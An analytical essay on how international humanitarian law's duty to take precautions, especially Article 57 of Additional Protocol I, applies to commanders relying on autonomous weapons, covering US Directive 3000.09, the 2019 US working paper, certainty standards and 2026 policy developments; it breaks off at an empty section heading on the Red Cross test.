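# Relying on autonomous weapons: what the duty to take precautions asks of commanders

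## The duty of precautions and the features a commander relies on

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Since 1977, one of its main treaties has listed the precautions that attackers must take to spare civilians. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. The duty to take precautions applies to these weapons as it does to any others, but it binds people, so a person has to take the precautions.

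A commander is about to launch a small missile that will fly to an area of countryside, search it for mobile rocket launchers and strike the first one it recognises. The commander has chosen the area and has some idea of what else is there. After the launch, what the missile hits will depend on its sensor, its software and whatever is driving through the area in the next half hour. So the commander has to decide beforehand whether the weapon's built-in properties and its settings for this mission are good enough to rely on in that place at that time. What must the commander do and know before making that decision?

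### Article 57, duty by duty

The main legal text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its opening paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in military operations. Quéguiner (2006) argues in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that this requirement has force of its own, though many lawyers read it as only a preamble. Most of the article governs attacks, meaning acts of violence against the enemy, but constant care applies to all military operations, including troop movements and manoeuvres before any fighting. Because it applies more widely than the duties that govern attacks, it must require something they don't. On that reading, it would apply to the staff who prepare a weapon for its mission, before anyone has decided to fire it.

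For attacks, the article imposes a specific duty of target verification. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military and not specially protected. Quéguiner illustrates this with American strikes in Iraq in 2003 on senior leaders, whom US forces located partly by intercepting satellite telephones. An intercept is good evidence of where a phone is, but its owner may have handed it to somebody else. An autonomous weapon also works from indirect evidence, such as a radar signal or a shape.

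The same people must take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians. For the commander with the missile, this duty applies to the choice between that missile and, say, a crewed aircraft, as well as to the size of the search area and the hour of launch. The ICRC adds that the duty can sometimes require choosing a weapon that its user can quickly deactivate over one that its user cannot.

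Planners must also meet the requirement of proportionality, which means refraining from an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. In an ordinary strike, planners at least know the target's location when they make them. With the missile, the harm depends on where in the area the strike falls, so the forecast has to cover both a launcher in an empty field and a launcher beside a clinic.

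An attack already under way must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This is possible only if someone can still learn something new and act on it. If a missile has no data link, nothing will become apparent to the commander after launch, so the commander's earlier decisions matter more.

Attackers must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit it. Griffiths (2021), in *Feasible precautions during urban attacks*, contrasts a remote air-defence site, where an attack would not affect civilians and no duty to warn arises, with the same site inside a city. Finally, where several objectives would yield a similar military advantage, the attacker must select the one that endangers civilians least. A weapon that strikes the first matching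 target it finds does not compare objectives, so the commander can follow this rule only by choosing the area and target type.

The phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" does not specify rank. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recounts that at the diplomatic conference of 1974 to 1977, Switzerland and Austria thought only the higher levels of command could realistically carry these duties. Switzerland entered a reservation to the paragraph when it ratified the Protocol and withdrew it in 2005. The prevailing view now is that the duties depend on whether a person has discretion. Under the British military manual, they apply to everyone from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, provided the person has some discretion in how to carry out the attack. According to a Sanremo Roundtable paper from the International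 Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), the duty falls on people who have both the authority and the practical capability to take precautions, and it usually continues until the attack takes place.

The officer who draws the search area for an autonomous weapon has some discretion. An engineer who chose the sensor ten years earlier had a good deal, but was not planning an attack, and the commander has to work with that choice.

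The Protocol binds only its parties, of which the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified. Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding, fills most of the gap because it binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The ICRC finds a customary counterpart for every part of Article 57, from constant care (Rule 15 in its study of custom) to the choice of the least dangerous objective (Rule 21). Griffiths, a British Army major, goes slightly less far, describing several of the article's specific rules as custom. Sari treats target verification, the duty that matters most for a weapon that finds its own targets, as settled customary law.

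### Feasibility, and why the drafters dropped "shall ensure"

What the duty requires depends largely on the word "feasible", which Article 57 does not define. The delegates could not agree on a definition. According to Griffiths, the negotiating record shows only a shared understanding that the word balances humanitarian considerations against the success of military operations. States including Belgium, Canada and the United Kingdom later declared when ratifying that feasible means "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. Protocols to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries, use the same definition.

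The standard therefore depends on resources and conditions. An army without surveillance drones does not break the rule by failing to fly them, and an army that has them may be unable to fly them in a dust storm. Quéguiner likewise rejects any duty to possess sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but insists that a force systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. Griffiths argues that a force that cannot fly a drone must still consider sending soldiers to check on foot, if it can. Sari counts the danger to troops who would have to gather the extra information, and competing demands on scarce surveillance assets, as military considerations in the balance.

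According to Griffiths, what is feasible at the time of an attack also depends on advance planning. This matters for complicated weapons, because a unit that never asked for a missile's test results has a weak case for claiming, an hour before launch, that it had no time to read them.

The duty is therefore an obligation of conduct rather than an obligation of result, which would require a particular outcome. A surgeon, for example, owes proper care, and a patient's death does not by itself prove a breach. States chose this kind of duty deliberately, as the drafting history in Sari shows. At a meeting of government experts in 1971, critics objected that the identification requirement put too heavy a burden on commanders who lack the information to be certain. The ICRC's 1973 draft offered two versions, under which those who plan an attack either "shall ensure" that the objectives are duly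 identified as military objectives or "shall take all reasonable steps to ensure" it. The United Kingdom supported the milder version because it considered the absolute obligation implied by "shall ensure" unrealistic. Belgium applied a civil-law distinction and classed precautions as duties of means rather than duties of result. The conference settled on "everything feasible".

The outcome of a strike is therefore weak evidence of whether the commander did what the law required. A missile may kill civilians by mistake even though the commander took every feasible precaution. A commander who checked nothing has breached the duty even if the missile happens to hit a real launcher. Judging a commander's reliance on a weapon means looking at what the commander knew, and could have found out, before launch. National formulas differ on how certain the commander had to be.

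### Weapons that match what they sense

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapon systems, though the competing definitions overlap heavily. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 and the ICRC both focus on weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. In June 2026, the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons proposed a text that uses the words "identify, select, and engage". None of these definitions requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC includes mines, certain loitering munitions (which circle over an area in search of a target) and the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or homing in on a target that a person has already chosen, and software that only advises people.

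Definitions of autonomous weapons differ on borderline cases. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes the CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle with laser and infrared sensors. The Pentagon calls weapons of this type semi-autonomous because a person has selected the group of vehicles beforehand, whereas the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons includes sensor-fused munitions. The label matters a great deal to anyone drafting a treaty but less to the commander, who in either case has not picked the individual vehicle.

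An autonomous weapon selects targets by comparing sensor measurements of its surroundings with a target profile, a stored description of the kind of thing it should strike. The profile may be a radar signature, a shape, a heat pattern or, in a mine, a weight. Software, or a mechanical fuse in a simple weapon, makes the comparison, and the weapon applies force if the match is close enough. Features of the object that are not in the profile have no effect. In systems that score the match, raising the threshold reduces false positives, cases in which the system classes something as a target that is not one, but makes the weapon pass over more real targets.

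Because its surroundings trigger the strike, the people who configure and launch such a weapon may not know the exact target, place or time. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, point out that this also means people decide to use force earlier, based on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the strike.

Target profiles also raise a legal difficulty, because a profile describes a category, whereas target verification concerns the particular thing the attacker is about to hit. As Sari argues, the fact that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. How much this matters depends on what else shares the measured features. The ICRC considers a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine type less likely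 to react to a merchant ship. A weapon for striking utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over is much more dangerous, since fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. A more accurate sensor would not help with the trucks, because those driven by civilians would still match the profile and the weapon would still hit them.

### Fixed and programmable features

A weapon's fixed features are those a commander cannot change for a mission, and its programmable features are settings the commander can choose beforehand. These terms are only for sorting features and have no legal force of their own. The closest military counterpart to this distinction comes from Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who describes two ways the US military has restricted its autonomous weapons. Engineers code specific classes of target into the recognition algorithm, and the weapon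 searches only within an assigned area and for an authorised duration.

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) is simple enough to sort this way. The United States developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers that hid, fired and moved away. It could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy any target whose signature matched one in its approved library.

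| Feature of LOCAAS | Kind | Consequence for the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and recognition algorithm | Fixed | Determine which objects count as a match |
| Warhead | Fixed | Determines the harm to people and things near the target |
| Fuel load | Fixed | Limits flight and search together, so a closer target area leaves more fuel for searching |
| No data link | Fixed | Rules out recall after launch |
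| Target library | Can be either | Engineers record the signatures; some designs may let a planner choose among them |
| Search area | Programmable | Determines what else the weapon may come across |
| Search time | Programmable | Determines how far the commander's information can go out of date |

LOCAAS did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lengthened. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. The lack of a link was a fixed feature, so a commander could reduce the risk only through the weapon's settings. Tight settings would presumably have made the weapon less useful for its purpose, which was to look for targets that had moved.

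Area and time are connected because a moving target can travel farther the longer a weapon takes to arrive. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, flew towards the estimated position of a ship. If it found nothing there, it searched the whole area the ship could have reached at top speed since the launch. After a quarter of an hour, a ship that makes 30 knots may be anywhere within 7.5 nautical miles of its old position, a circle of about 180 square nautical miles. After half an hour, the radius is 15 miles and the area about 700 square miles. Doubling the time quadruples the area and, if traffic is evenly spread, the number of other ships for the radar to find.

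### Reliability, predictability and the situation

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its designers built it to do under stated conditions. Predictability is how well a user can foresee what it will do, and with what effects, in a given situation. A system can have either one without the other, though people often confuse them. An anti-vehicle mine that explodes every time something heavy enough crosses it is highly reliable, but the soldier who laid it cannot foresee whether the vehicle will be a tank or a bus. A munition that fails one time in five, always by dropping inert into the sea, is unreliable but fairly predictable.

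The ICRC divides a weapon's performance into several parts. The target profile has to fit the legal definition of a military objective, the sensor has to detect the right information, the software or fuse has to respond correctly, and the strike has to land where the weapon aimed it. Engineers can measure the sensor, the fuse and the accuracy of the strike on a test range. Whether the profile picks out only military objectives depends on what else is in the area, so engineers cannot establish that on a test range for every place where a commander might use the weapon.

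The share of a weapon's matches that are correct depends on where it is used, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a recogniser matches 95 per cent of real launchers and wrongly matches 1 per cent of lorries. In a stretch of desert with 10 launchers and 10 lorries, it will produce on average 9.5 correct matches and 0.1 false ones, so about 99 per cent of its matches are launchers. In a motorway corridor with 10 launchers and 2,000 lorries, the same recogniser will produce on average 9.5 correct matches and 20 false ones, so about two-thirds of its matches are lorries. In practice the 1 per cent error rate would probably change too, since rain, camouflage or an unfamiliar make of lorry can affect it.

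So a claim that a system is "99 per cent accurate" is of little use to a commander unless it specifies where and among what objects, because confidence in a system is justified only for a particular situation. Work's example of CAPTOR illustrates this, though Work does not quite draw this conclusion. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, was anchored to the ocean floor, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at a hostile one. Work rates the risk of an unintended engagement as extremely low because there were no civilian objects in the mine's undersea surroundings, it ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them. Only the filter against surface ships is part of the mine itself. The other reasons depend on the location and on coordination among allies, so they would not carry over with the mine to different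 waters.

The enemy is also trying to change the situation. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and other deceptions, and considers these weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. It compares them with guided bombs. Smoke can defeat laser guidance and false satellite signals can defeat GPS guidance, so a commander who does not know which kind of guidance a bomb has cannot tell which countermeasure to worry about. Griffiths notes that even without enemy interference, munitions that can land within a metre of their aim point may go astray in a city because of crowded radio frequencies or gusts between tall buildings.

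### What legal review and testing can tell a commander

Most of what commanders know about a weapon's fixed features comes from lawyers and engineers who examined it long before the mission. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to conduct a legal review when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but has an Army regulation on such reviews. The reviewer considers the normal or expected circumstances of use. In the ICRC's view, reviewers can do this only if they can understand, predict and explain how the weapon behaves. The ICRC also says that any change that affects how the weapon selects or engages targets, including one that comes about through machine learning, calls for a new review.

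The figures come from testing. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires checks of hardware and software as well as realistic operational tests. Together with training and doctrine, these must "provide sufficient confidence" that the system will function as anticipated against adversaries who adapt, and will complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. The earlier wording was "ensure", and Paul Scharre calls the new phrase a softer requirement in his annotated copy of the directive for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023). The diplomats softened their wording in the same way in the 1970s, and the directive probably changed for a similar reason: no finite series of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every situation that an enemy might create.

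A commander faces particular conditions, which may differ from the expected ones described in a review or test report. After a workshop with 27 legal experts in Stockholm, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) reported in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* apparent agreement that users need at least some knowledge of how a system works and how it will interact with its surroundings. States differed on how much knowledge the law requires and how far ahead of a strike users can make their assessments. Boulanin and colleagues set a minimum, stating that using a weapon would most likely be unlawful if nobody could sufficiently foresee its operation, behaviour and effects.

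Much of the commander's work before launching the missile is therefore to compare the vehicles, weather and traffic in tonight's search area with those in the engineers' tests of the recogniser. The more they differ, the less the commander can rely on the test results, and the more the commander has to compensate with a smaller area, a shorter time limit, another look at the ground or a different weapon.

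## The United States test: when reliance is reasonable

In a March 2019 working paper, the United States explained when it thinks a commander may rely on an autonomous function. The six-page paper, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, was written for the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva. It describes three ways of using autonomy, each with different conditions for relying on the machine, but gives no formula.

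In the American view, a command fulfils its IHL duties collectively, so each soldier does not have to perform every duty. For example, the officer who controls the surveillance aircraft may decide whether a second look at the target is feasible, while a subordinate unit delivers the warning. Everyone who takes part in an attack must still show "due regard" for reducing the risk to civilians. The United States judges due regard by the general practice of states and the common standards of the military profession.

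The United States also distinguishes activating a weapon from attacking with it. A crew that switches on its ship's defensive gun when nothing is approaching has not yet attacked anything. If a missile appears an hour later and the gun fires, an attack takes place, though no one decided on it at that moment. The crew's precautions are then whatever it did when it switched the gun on and while it kept watch.

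### Three uses of autonomy

In the first use, the operator has already chosen the target, and the autonomous function helps the weapon hit it. In the American example, an operator identifies an enemy air-defence battery and fires a missile, which compares the emissions it detects with a library of signatures and guides itself to the battery. The United States sees hardly any legal difference between this and firing a "dumb" missile at the same battery. Relying on the function is reasonable to the degree that it finds and hits the correct target accurately and consistently. If tests show that the function only makes a lawful missile more accurate, relying on it is clearly appropriate, because IHL does not forbid greater precision. If the function made the missile strike civilian objects at random, the weapon would be inherently indiscriminate and unlawful to use.

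In the second use, the machine informs a person, who then decides whether to strike. For example, a counter-battery radar works out where incoming shells came from so that artillery can fire back. The commander may treat its result as one source of information among several. Whether the commander may strike based on that result depends on further factors, which the United States explains in more detail than anything else in the paper.

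The third use covers the commander whose missile searches for rocket launchers, because the weapon engages targets that nobody knew of when it was activated. The United States gives the example of an active protection system, which shoots down approaching rockets and missiles. The commander knows that an attack is possible but not when it will come or from where. To respect the distinction between military objectives and civilians, the commander must intend to fire at incoming projectiles, and the system must select and engage them with "sufficient reliability". The commander must also judge that the risk to civilians from activating the system is not excessive. That judgment is easier to make if the system fires only at projectiles and its rounds destroy themselves in flight when they miss. Even then, the commander must take any further feasible precautions, such as warning civilian air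 traffic and monitoring the system.

The active protection system is a favourable example because very few civilian objects fly towards a tank at the speed of a rocket. A system that reliably detects fast incoming objects will therefore almost always fire at something military. A missile that looks for launchers among lorries lacks that advantage, so "sufficient reliability" has to mean more for the missile than for the active protection system, although the United States uses one phrase for the whole category.

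The United States warns that a weapon developed for one use may cause unexpected problems in another. Suppose engineers tested the missile only against air-defence batteries that operators had already located. If a commander sends it to search a whole province for batteries, the tests don't show what it will do when there is no battery and something else is emitting a similar signal. The missile is the same, but the commander has taken over the operator's task of judging, before firing, whether a battery is there.

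### Autonomy as a required precaution

The United States says that the law may sometimes require the use of autonomous weapons, though most of the debate is about whether the law permits them. Because the duty of precautions covers the choice of weapon, using an available and reliable autonomous function that makes a strike more accurate "could also be deemed a feasible precaution".

In the example, an army wants to stop enemy forces from entering an area. It could lay a marked and monitored minefield or shell the approaches. A new system that targets only incoming enemy forces might endanger civilians less than either. In that case, the United States says, using the system might even count as an additional precaution that the army should take.

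The reasoning is sound, but its conclusion depends on what the army would otherwise have done. A weapon that can tell a tank from a bus is an improvement on shelling a road, but it may not be an improvement on a crewed aircraft whose pilot looks at each vehicle. The example also assumes that the system is more discriminate, which the commander has to find out. Since the duty covers only what is feasible, it would not oblige an army to buy such a system, just as Quéguiner finds no duty to possess sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. An army that already had one would find it harder to justify shelling the road.

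The United States still holds this view. It argued in a paper for a UN conference in November 2026 that appropriate use of autonomous functions can improve compliance with IHL and reduce risks to civilians (quoted by the Bulgarian news site Actualno in *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, 2026). The 2019 paper lists some benefits that come only after a strike. Weapons could keep logs for investigators, flag unusual uses for review and record where their own munitions failed to explode. Such records would give later commanders better evidence of how the weapon behaves outside a test range, though they would come too late to help the commander who launched it.

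### The three factors for an automated assessment

The United States gives a non-exhaustive list of three factors that bear on whether a person may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective. The first is an understanding of how accurately and consistently the machine avoids mistaking civilian objects for military ones. The second is whether the operator gives the assessment appropriate weight alongside other relevant information. The third is how urgent the decision is.

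Two examples show how the factors work together. In the first, the system has a very low rate of false positives, even compared with a person doing the same job. Intelligence reports point to the kind of threat the system has identified, and combat is under way. Relying on the system's assessment seems reasonable, and the operator may strike if the other legal requirements are met. In the second, the system has a significant rate of false positives, no quick decision is needed, and the circumstances contradict the system's assessment. It would not be reasonable to strike immediately, and the operator should first look for more information.

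All three factors favour reliance in the first example and oppose it in the second. Cases are harder when the factors conflict. A ship's crew might have ten seconds to act when a highly accurate system identifies an aircraft as hostile but every other indication is that it is an airliner. Urgency and accuracy favour firing, while context weighs against it. The United States does not say which should prevail. Urgency is also an awkward factor because a lack of time may excuse a commander for not checking further but does not make the machine more accurate.

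The factors were also written for a person who sees the machine's output before deciding. In the third use nobody does, so the commander has to apply them in advance. The accuracy factor needs little change. To weigh the machine's assessment against other information, the commander has to study the search area beforehand and keep the weapon out of places where the information is poor. Urgency changes most, because a planned mission may leave hours for preparation, and the commander has no reason to hurry just because the missile will later select a target in a fraction of a second.

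The United States does not state anywhere what rate of false positives is "very low" or "significant". There is a good reason for this. As the invented recogniser showed, the same rate can be harmless in a desert and disastrous on a motorway, so a single permitted rate would be too strict in some places and too lax in others. But without a figure, two careful officers with the same test report can reach opposite conclusions, and neither has clearly misapplied the United States test.

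### How certain a commander must be

In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, school or other object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers these rules, and states have adopted different formulas, so the law on doubt does not supply the missing figure.

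When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule about persons applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be a lawful one. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States relies on the commander's good-faith belief, based on the information available at the time. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual has also required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

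Only the Norwegian formula is easy to express as a number. If a recogniser's matches in a given area are launchers one time in three, the weapon fails even this standard, however good its sensor is. If they are launchers 60 per cent of the time, it passes in Norway, but a French or Spanish officer could hardly call that reasonable certainty, and a 40 per cent chance of hitting a lorry is surely a substantial doubt for a British officer. The American formula is the hardest to apply here because it concerns the commander's state of mind. An officer who never asked about the traffic could sincerely believe that the missile would hit a launcher. The requirement of good faith restrains such an officer only in combination with due regard and the duty to find out what is feasible.

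All these formulas suit someone looking at a particular object. The commander of an autonomous weapon has no such object in view, so any confidence must be about whatever objects the weapon later matches to its target profile.

In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Schmitt and Schauss argue that the level of certainty required before a strike should vary with the strike's military advantage and the risk that comes with an error. A commander would need to be surer before striking a minor target in a crowded street than before striking a missile launcher that is about to fire from an empty valley. This matches how soldiers reason and explains why the formulas are so vague.

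A simple model with invented values shows what the argument implies. A is the value of hitting a real launcher, H is the harm of hitting a lorry instead, and the model assumes that both can be measured in the same unit. If p is the chance that the object is a launcher, the expected gain exceeds the expected harm when pA > (1 − p)H, or p > H / (A + H). If the gain and the harm are equal, the commander needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that the object is a launcher. If the harm is four times the gain, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. If the gain is four times the harm, it falls to 20 per cent, and the commander could strike an object that was almost four times as likely to be a lorry as a launcher.

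That last result is hard to accept. Proportionality allows planners to weigh civilian harm against military advantage only once they have a military objective to attack. Verifying the target is a separate duty, and a sliding scale with no minimum would let a target's value make up for not knowing whether it is a military objective. The argument therefore needs a minimum standard, and the Norwegian one is an obvious candidate.

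A sliding scale is also difficult to build into a weapon. A commander who can set the match threshold could raise it for a less valuable target or a busier area. But the weapon will usually apply one threshold throughout the mission, whether a vehicle is in an empty field or beside a clinic. The commander would have to set it for the riskiest place in the search area, or exclude that place from the search. The threshold is also only a score for resemblance, so the commander cannot tell from it how likely a match is to be correct.

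### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States ends its argument with three practical measures: rigorous testing, training and doctrine that keep a weapon's use in line with its design, and legal review. The Pentagon's main rules on these measures are in Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter first issued in 2012 as deputy secretary of defense (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

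Besides realistic tests, the 2023 version of the directive requires new tests after the system changes. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended must break it off or, if it has a data link, request further input from the operator. Designers must make the controls easy for trained operators to understand, show operators the system's status and give them clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. The armed services must train both operators and commanders in what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including under enemy interference. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), those who authorise or operate the weapon must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

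The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate, and it does not require a person to approve each strike, though officials sometimes suggest that it does. In June 2026 a defence official told the news outlet NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that engages targets without further human intervention.

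*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, available in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review for urgent military need. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had so far had to undergo it. Either no proposal had met the conditions or some had received waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons after the directive was updated that year. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver to the congressional defence committees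 within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA's summary of the law.

Classification also affects the review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons that can act autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous weapons only because doctrine restricts how troops may use them. How well that restriction works depends on how well troops are trained to follow it.

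#### Its status in 2026

The directive may change soon or may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. It distinguishes reliability from robustness, which includes continuing to work outside the intended conditions. A commander whose search area differs from the test range needs a robust system, and a good reliability figure does not show that a system is robust.

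A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could compress testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. Gallego (2026) credited the existing directive with procedures that keep weapons within a geographic area, allow people to stop them and make them hard for an enemy to manipulate. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update, because the military has its own reasons to want weapons that work. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the update should extend the directive to the software that assigns targets to drones, since that software increasingly determines which targets are chosen.

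The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. Officials may have approved an update and kept it internal. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that they did this when they revised the military's targeting doctrine in April. That doctrine states that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems" and that relying on AI alone raises serious legal and moral problems.

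Congress may settle part of the matter. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the directive's review into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

According to Hindustan Times' *Rules about LAWS*, an opinion article, the Trump administration announced in March 2026 that its policy did not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. But the wording probably comes from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress and does not speak for the administration. It updated its primer on 26 March, and earlier editions had already described US policy in those terms. American diplomats did discuss these weapons at a meeting in Geneva that ended on 6 March, where several states wanted binding language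 on human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life. The US representatives would not accept fixed thresholds and restated their long-standing position, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports.

### Trusting testers and reviewers

Under the American test, a commander needs to understand how accurate the weapon is, but must rely on testers for the figures and on lawyers for the finding that the weapon has lawful uses. The commander then decides whether a particular mission is one of those uses. Legal scholars disagree about where in this process human judgement and responsibility for mistakes should lie.

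Jensen (2020) argues in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error) in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law does not require a human decision for every strike, only that the attack comply with the law. People misjudge targets because they are tired, frightened or angry, so requiring their judgement means accepting their errors. If a machine made fewer mistakes, more civilians would die under such a requirement.

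Jensen's argument is persuasive where engineers can show that the machine does better than people in the conditions at hand. But human and machine errors are distributed differently. A tired gunner may mistake one lorry for a launcher, while the next gunner gets it right. If recognition software misidentifies a certain make of lorry, every missile using that software has the same flaw, and an average taken over many tests can hide it. Jensen's argument also doesn't change the decision to launch. Somebody must still judge whether the machine's record applies to this place, and its average performance cannot establish that.

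Corn (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, expects the decisive choices to move from the battlefield to development and procurement. Once a weapon selects its own targets, the people who specify, test and approve it do more to determine whether it strikes lawfully than the officer who launches it. If a strike is unlawful, holding only the officer responsible would miss most of what went wrong. Heather Roff has also looked for responsibility in development and acquisition.

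Article 57 does not apply to engineers and procurement officials, so shifting responsibility to them would need some other legal basis, such as the duty to review new weapons or a state's responsibility for its armed forces. Developers also do not know where and when anyone will use the weapon, so they could not take over the commander's part of the judgement even if the law allowed it. A better reading of Corn's argument is that it makes more people responsible for the weapon, while the commander remains responsible too.

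By contrast, the Pentagon's public position, as the official told NOTUS, is that responsibility for lawful use lies with "the human operator and the chain of command". Operators thus answer for a weapon whose properties they did not help choose, which is fair only if the people who chose and tested those properties did their work well and passed on the results. In *Trust but Verify* (2018), Roff and the philosopher David Danks doubted that current practice gives soldiers a proper basis for trust. A good track record is enough for a machine that behaves predictably, but they did not expect truly autonomous weapons to behave predictably in the changing conditions of war.

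Recent evidence about the Pentagon's testing and oversight is mixed. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is a good sign, since finding risks is part of their job. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, which is more worrying. The sample is small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon office that helps teach its guidelines had filled only three of ten authorised posts. The administration has also asked Congress to cut the budget of the Pentagon's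 operational test office by two-thirds, as Liang reports, although the Senate bill would give that office more to do.

Meanwhile, approvals are becoming faster. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, some of which operate with considerable autonomy. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Officials must use test results that another service has already accepted, and they may issue interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November. A separate programme is to develop a way of buying autonomous systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according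 to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

There is a humanitarian argument for speed, because a base without defences against drones is dangerous for everyone on it. Repeating an identical test would also teach nobody anything. The risk is that tests will be treated as identical when the settings differ. Under the memorandum, officials share results among commanders who face the same threat, but the same drone may approach a desert outpost or an airfield beside a city, and the interceptor's errors have very different consequences in each place. In the 2019 paper, urgency was a reason to act on an assessment during combat, whereas under the memorandum it affects decisions months earlier, while people are still establishing how accurate the weapon is.

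A commander cannot repeat the tests, but can ask which software version and which of the three uses they covered. If the approval is interim, the commander should also ask what remains unfinished. If nobody in the chain of command can answer, the commander lacks the understanding of accuracy that comes first in the American test, and has no reasonable basis for relying on the weapon among civilians, however many officials have approved it.

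## The Red Cross test and the treaty talks of 2026

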